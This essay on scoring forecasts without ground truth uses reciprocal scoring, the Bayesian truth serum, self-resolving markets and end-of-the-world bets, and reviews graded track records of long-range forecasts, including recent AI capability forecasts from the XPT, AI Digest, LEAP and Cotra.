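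The organiser estimates a policy's effect by asking for two forecasts, one as things stand and one that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, and taking the difference between them. Because adoption is immediate, forecasters needn't consider what sort of crisis would have led to it.

The hope is that people who have to guess each other's answers without talking will settle on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. But people may also settle on an answer that takes less work to find. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three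 agree. Each answer is an equilibrium, because if all three give it, none of them gains by switching alone.

The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always does the serious work and the others know that somebody does, if the prize is worth the effort, and if everyone believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves.

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which this could still fail. Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. They may ignore evidence that they think the other group hasn't seen. They may be lazy, or arrange answers with a friend in the other group. Anonymous membership makes collusion harder, and large groups make it more likely that both groups have seen the same evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that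 they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

### Two experiments on Covid and other questions

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery for $100 prizes regardless of their forecasts. The table shows median errors, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

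| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring and ordinary scoring worked about equally well for central forecasts (p = 0.40). Across the whole range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03), producing about two-thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring.

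This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. People in the reciprocal group were told that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, so the experiment tested the payment and that advice together. The superforecasters were also competing for accuracy prizes, with real outcomes less than four weeks away, which gave them a reason to be accurate that a panel forecasting extinction would not have.

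People also weren't very good at predicting the superforecasters' answers. Those paid to match the superforecasters gave a median of about 122,000 new Covid cases in India on 30 June, but the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. The other two groups of the public said about 118,000. Members of the public apparently predicted the superforecasters' answers by making their own best guess about the world, which is what the researchers wanted.

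The second study applied the method to counterfactuals. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would change the number of American Covid deaths. They thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save over 40,000 lives in 2020. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with correlations of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

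Later research supported some of these rankings. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people among the least effective policies, and a study of 114 European areas also found that restrictions on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed.

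In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at 15%. Their most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was wrong.

### The tournament on existential risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. It also proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict which questions others will find informative, which explanations insightful and which safety measures effective.

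The Forecasting Research Institute tried part of this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

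*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This doesn't show that they misjudged AI, or that the lower estimates are better. They could have made this error by assuming that others thought as they did. People near the middle of a group can predict the middle by making that assumption, but people with unusual views will be far off. Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't favour either side, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

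The tournament also casts doubt on one of the assumptions behind reciprocal scoring, that people who work hard on a question expect other hard workers to reach the same answer. The experts and superforecasters hardly changed their answers after four months of discussion, even though they were offered money for persuading the other side. A forecaster in that position has to predict the answers of two groups, and the median depends partly on who stays. A commenter on the institute's announcement reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

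### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers without rewarding agreement. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who choose answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who chooses $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ scores

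$$\log_2\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\log_2\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second rewards accurate predictions of what others will say, and is zero if the predictions are perfect. The organiser chooses the positive number $\alpha$, which sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose the question is whether a one-year pause in AI development in 2026 would have made a catastrophe less likely. Before forming an opinion, every respondent thinks the share who will say yes is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Each then treats their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Those who favour yes now see an 80% chance that the share is 40%, so they expect a share of 34% on average. Those who favour no expect 22%.

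The actual share turns out to be 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 26% for yes and 73% for no. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| No | 60% | 73% | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.40 |

The minority wins because it was larger than people expected. Those who said no might wish they had lied, but they couldn't have known in advance that lying would score better. They saw a 60% chance that only 10% of people would say yes, in which case a yes would have scored −1.20 on the first term. They therefore expected −0.48 from saying yes and 0.03 from saying no. Those who favoured yes expected 0.25 from saying yes and −0.18 from saying no, so both groups expected to score best by answering honestly.

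The method works because people who hold an opinion have reason to estimate its popularity higher than others do, so they expect others to underestimate it. For honesty to be an equilibrium, respondents must start from the same beliefs about the population and update them by Bayes' rule. Two respondents must draw the same conclusion about the population if, and only if, they hold the same opinion. The group must also be large enough that one answer hardly changes the averages. The organiser doesn't need to know the shared starting beliefs.

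*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But people know whether they recognise a brand, while an honest answer about the effects of an AI pause can still be wrong.

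### Markets that settle on a late forecast

Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum are both forms of peer prediction, which scores people's answers against other people's. The simplest form pays two people for giving similar answers, which encourages them to hold back what they know.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anybody investigates. Each person then gets a private clue that points the right way 80% of the time. A forecaster whose clue favours the claim should put the chance at 50%. A colleague will say 50% if their clue is also favourable and 6% if it isn't, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. The best prediction of the colleague's answer is the average, about 28%, so a forecaster paid for agreement will say 28% instead of 50%.

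The problem disappears if the colleague sees the forecaster's answer first and believes it. The colleague will then end at 80% after a second favourable clue or 20% after an unfavourable one. These average 50%, which is what the forecaster believes.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it gives the claim a probability $r$, a trader who moved the market from $q_0$ to $q_1$ earns

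$$r\log_2\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

A trader who moves the forecast from 20% to 50% gains 0.92 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.28 if it is 20%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so traders can't profit by all giving the same number.

Traders still have a reason to mislead the last trader, because the payment formula rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on an uncertain one. The market therefore pays the last few traders a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. Enough people then trade after each scored trader for their evidence to outweigh any one trader's attempt to mislead. If everyone's clues are right 80% of the time, the paper's formula for the number of later traders requires at least six. It requires more when different clues would leave a trader with nearly the same belief. An organiser who wants to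 score 20 traders on average and pay ten a flat fee would set the chance of closing after each forecast at 1 in 30.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, under five assumptions:

- Traders are rational and care only about their average earnings, and all of them know this about one another.
- They share the same starting beliefs.
- Different clues always lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can work out from a forecast what its author knew.
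- Once the truth is given, one person's clue says nothing about another's.
- Every clue is at least slightly informative, and none is conclusive.

An ordinary market that settles on its own closing price has no such protection. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value, since traders would be betting only on what other traders will pay. In one case, researchers running markets on scientific replications settled them at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The markets had correctly predicted 75% of replication outcomes. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this isn't evidence that the markets would have predicted as well without that expectation.

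The design by Srinivasan and colleagues avoids the bubble, but the other traders' earnings depend on the last one, who gets the same fee for careful work as for a careless guess. The paper suggests putting trusted people in the final places or averaging several late forecasts. It describes the results of earlier tests of similar methods as mixed and leaves tests of its own market to future work.

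### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods reward people for anticipating what others will say, which could preserve a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster finds an error in a report that both teams are using. She now puts a risk at 10% but expects the other team to say 2%. Saying 2% would worsen her expected score by $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ under an ordinary Brier score, but reciprocal scoring would instead worsen it by the same amount if she said 10%. She therefore has as strong an incentive to conform under reciprocal scoring as she would have to be honest under the Brier score.

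The market can amplify a shared error. In the earlier example, one favourable clue justified moving from 20% to 50%. If three traders get that clue from the same report, but each treats the others' forecasts as separate evidence, the market's forecast rises to 94%.

The Covid study shows that good forecasters can agree and be badly wrong. Their combined median was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Just under 379,000 people died in 2020. Almost 317,000 more had died in 2021 by late September, which was already above the median forecaster's 95th percentile for the whole year. Nobody could have detected these errors from the teams' close agreement about which policies worked. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies correctly, and Karger and colleagues point out that other projections for 2020 were similar as late as September 2020.

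The paper's main reply to the objection is to choose forecasters with excellent records. If the other team is known to be well calibrated, a forecaster who copies a bias they imagine it has will score worse. This is persuasive for questions like those on which the forecasters earned their records, but superforecasters mostly earned theirs on questions that resolved within two years. The formal model behind reciprocal scoring also assumes that each person's research gives an independent and unbiased estimate of the truth, which rules out a shared error.

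A better solution is for the forecaster who finds the error to explain it to everyone. If both teams accept her explanation, the medians move and she no longer has to choose between honesty and money. Another option is to give up on a single consensus. Karger and colleagues describe a project on China that identified four schools of thought and suggested that the best forecasters would be those able to predict what each school would say. This tests whether people understand the arguments without requiring the schools to agree.

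The truth serum protects dissenters better than reciprocal scoring does. If 5% of people dissent because they have found an error, and the typical prediction was 1%, their answer earns 2.3 bits on the first term. Prelec and two colleagues later proposed treating the surprisingly popular answer as the one most likely to be true. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, many people wrongly say yes, and those who know better expect others to make that mistake. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, even if most people say yes. This works when some people know the answer and understand the common mistake, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about extinction by 2100.

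Often the only alternative to an imperfect incentive is no incentive, and people in the 2021 experiment did worse without one. As with LEAP's scenario vote, a record should keep the forecaster's own probability beside the prediction of what others will say, even though only the prediction earns money now. Readers can then see when a forecaster knowingly disagreed with the consensus, and score the probability if an outcome ever arrives.

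### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that the optimist would pay first. In January 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI that isn't aligned with human interests has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The growth bet of August 2026 didn't need payment in advance, because either side could expect to collect if it won.

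Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 and expects to repay $200 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the chance that the world ends in this way. He breaks even at

$$100 = 200(1-p)$$
$$p = 50\%$$

So the bet appears to show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 50% and Caplan put it below. But money in 2017 is worth more than the same amount in 2030, even after inflation. At a real interest rate $r$, over 13 years, the break-even probability is

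$$p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of about 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet, so Caplan (2017) describes the wager as mainly a bet that real rates will stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that its value lay in getting two prominent people on record.

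The two men may also face different interest rates. If Yudkowsky would otherwise have to borrow at 6% above inflation, he comes out ahead even if he is certain the world will survive, so his agreement sets no minimum on the probability he gives to the world ending. If Caplan could earn a safe 2%, his agreement suggests that he put the risk below 35%, assuming he was sure of being repaid. If he saw a 20% chance of default, he would have to put the risk below 19%. One reader, Ted Sanders, thought the most important question was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and settle it.

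Neither man was necessarily betting purely for profit. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, to exploit both streaks. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

The definition of a loss further limits what the result can show. If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, Caplan wins, even if AI has taken control of everything else. He also technically wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world. A win for Caplan also wouldn't show what will happen in the 2030s.

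Caplan has since made a second bet on the same terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. A later start raises the loan's interest rate. Someone who signed seven years before the deadline would pay about 10% a year above inflation, so it would be harder to dismiss their acceptance as a cheap way to borrow.

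But a collection of such bets would be a poor record of the risk, because anyone reading it would have survived. They would find that the optimists had won every bet that had come due, whether the risk had been 1% or 40%.

A commenter on Caplan's post describes an older bet that avoids part of this problem. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that both will happen. The bet tests his claim about what such an AI would do, not his guess about when it will arrive. But it has no deadline, so he could hold the $10 indefinitely without either of them learning who was right.

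## What scored records have shown

Most of the famous long-range predictions had no agreed judges and no stakes, but people have since graded some of them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the predictions accurate (Muehlhauser 2017).

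### Old predictions, graded late

The best-rated predictions included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright's judges graded the predictions separately on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that had not come true yet. Grades 4 and 5 were for predictions that were wrong or made no sense. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

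That rule can fail a prediction that most of the judges thought had come true. If five judges give a prediction a 2 and three give it a 3, it averages 2.4 and fails, but if four give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it averages 2 and passes. The judges also differed greatly in how many predictions they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded predictions, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

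Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also made a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Everything on the main list should therefore have been above 83%. If they had given each of the 100 predictions a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, in which "very likely" could mean as little as 65%, but the score would then be 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

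It is harder to say whether 45% was a good hit rate. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the company Arb Research to grade a different group of futurists, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains that he chose them because they had predicted developments somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about them carefully, and were not famous merely for having been right. Arb looked only at their nonfiction. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", and that futurism may work fine.

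The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher view after grading other futurists, and has criticised several of the more favourable assessments. The graders disagree partly because they chose different futurists and partly because some read old statements more generously. Admirers can point to Asimov's 1964 forecast that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But readers have disagreed about whether Heinlein was predicting mass space travel when he mentioned it in passing while discussing retirement on the Moon.

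Suppose that, of 100 old predictions, 35 are clearly right, 40 are clearly wrong and 25 could go either way. A strict grader would report a hit rate of 35%, a generous one 60%, and one who leaves out the doubtful cases 47%. Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" and Luu's criticism could both fit numbers like these. The gradings show that thoughtful people have made some specific and correct predictions decades ahead, but not how much confidence those people should have had.

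### Nuclear weapons and borders from 1988 to 2022

In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 people for the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare, after at least one test explosion, that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, who also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

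The study compared specialists with other well-educated forecasters. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group had worked on nuclear weapons or their spread, and 9 in the 1997 group had written about secession or border disputes. The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three periods.

| Topic | Share that changed within 25 years | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
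| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did well even at the longest range, scoring about 0.05 over 25 years. Someone who always forecast no change would have scored 0.12. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the cases would change, and gave each one a 12% chance of changing, would have scored 0.10.

When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their success did not come from giving every country high odds. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

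The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and everyone's errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the topics differ because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparably firm principles for predicting when a border will move.

The nuclear result is the best evidence so far that some people can forecast political events 25 years ahead, but it depends on changes of status in only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers' main test compares the two groups over 126 combinations of country and period, and the ten with a positive outcome all came from those three countries. Pakistan's tests followed India's within the year, so there may have been fewer than three independent events.

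Tetlock and colleagues tested how fragile the result was by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb after 2008, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. On another question, a nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997 the nuclear specialists had given an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others had said 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, with 0.01 against the others' 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war in the first decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

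The forecasts of nuclear war also run to 2097. The specialists put the chance of nuclear use within a century at 40%, and the others put it at 42%. The two groups are so close that using the first 25 years to decide whose later forecasts to trust would make little difference.

The study also had practical weaknesses. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who saw a 3% risk had to write zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Most people whose first answer was 10% or more also raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. At a constant risk, a 10% chance over 5 years becomes a 41% chance over 25. Anyone recording a cumulative forecast can do this calculation in a minute to check for the same mistake.

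The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Those conditions differ from those in AI, which has been fast-moving and turbulent.

### The existential risk tournament after three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested forecasts about AI itself, though over a much shorter period. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four of these, all about AI's abilities, participants expected much less progress than occurred.

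| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on the MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on the MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' figure for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

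The specialists gave each of the four outcomes a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, or 6 bits of evidence in the specialists' favour. But language models improved faster than expected at many things at once, and that one surprise could account for all four results. In that case the evidence is closer to the amount from a single question, between 1.1 and 1.9 bits.

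The specialists' advantage disappears when the questions on climate technology are included. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Someone who looked only at the AI questions could mistake the specialists' general optimism about technology for insight into AI.

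The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. A typical member of that sample would have ranked around the 3rd percentile in the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat the trend.

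This result is sobering for anyone who pays for expert forecasts, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do best on those. A rule that predicted no change would have done very badly on AI's score on the MATH benchmark.

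The number 38 also overstates how much the tournament has tested. If the results of $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Even if the correlation between questions were only 0.1, the 38 questions would provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but questions about several AI benchmarks, or several kinds of green technology, must be closely related.

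The institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose views about human extinction deserve more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

The test was too weak to show that accuracy is unrelated to concern about AI risk. The scores were based on so few separate events that luck affected them, and luck hides real relationships. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects lasting skill. If the reliability were 10% and the true correlation were 0.4, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.13. Chance alone can easily produce a correlation of that size in a group of 169 people. For now, the result does rule out the claim that the better forecasters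 in this tournament were clearly more worried, or clearly calmer, than the others.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The table shows the questions that asked for a number.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
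|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the human experts' baseline | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
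| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right apart from Cybench, but the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% came from pooling two groups whose errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

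Epoch AI first published the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to 13.

The forecasters' largest miss was on revenue, where they expected only about half of what the companies earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest. *AI 2027*, written a few months later, came much closer with its revenue prediction for the leading company.

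The forecasters erred in the opposite direction on public concern, expecting it to rise about fivefold when it rose by about half. The "no change" baseline would have been much more accurate on this question.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI abolished the fourth category, persuasion, which voided that question. A company's own risk levels are an awkward basis for scoring forecasts, because the company can raise them out of caution or change the scale.

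About a third of the respondents added 80% intervals to their forecasts. If the group were well calibrated, about 80% of those intervals would contain the outcome. The actual share averaged 77%, ranging from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This average is close to 80% but is limited evidence of good calibration, because more than 100 intervals on one question are all scored against the same outcome. The average covers only seven outcomes, and five of them are benchmark scores that tend to move together.

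Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it by then. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so the survey does not show whether people with short or long timelines understand AI better.

The comparison was narrow, though. The AI Digest recruited people mainly through its newsletter and its X account. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the "long" group still had timelines that AI researchers in general would call short. Few respondents were sceptics who expect AI to take many decades. Three-quarters also saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A survey of volunteers like these can show how well an AI-focused community forecasts, but not how it compares with people who would never have signed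 up. Strikingly, even this group underestimated revenue.

### LEAP's time horizons and Cotra's ten tasks

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours of human work. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

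On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute noted at the time that this already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The final error could be much larger. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that in the group's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May to about 6.7 hours by the end of December, roughly twice what the experts predicted. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April, it would pass 8 hours in October and reach about 12 by the end of December. The median expert gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

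METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its results, warns that it is not a complete record of the most capable models because METR's staff have limited time. When METR added the Mythos result in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the experts and superforecasters have very probably underestimated progress too, but the official outcome may depend on which models METR has had time to test.

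How the LEAP question resolves may also depend on the choice of tasks. In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI did worse on work that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Whoever resolves the LEAP question will have to decide whether the old tasks or the new ones count.

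METR had changed its tasks once before, in January. It said then that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included, and that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an earlier 80% figure of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is from December 2025 and is based on the older tasks, so the sevenfold rise to the Mythos result can't all count as progress.

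ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different assumptions about the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The same increase would give Mythos a horizon of 4.0 to 4.6 hours, and all three of LEAP's medians would have been too low in May. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A forecast of the doubling time is therefore safer for a long-lived record than a forecast of the level.

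The same forecasts would look far too high as predictions about ordinary research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success at OpenAI on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, still far below 80%. This doesn't count against LEAP's panellists, who were forecasting only METR's benchmark.

Cotra tried to avoid benchmarks by choosing practical tasks. In January 2026 she picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task during the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

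| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not done |
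| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by the end of December. If successes came evenly through the year, that would be about 2.5 and 0.6 by mid-August, which is close to what she found. Her estimate depends more on her sense of how far AI had progressed in each area, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on track.

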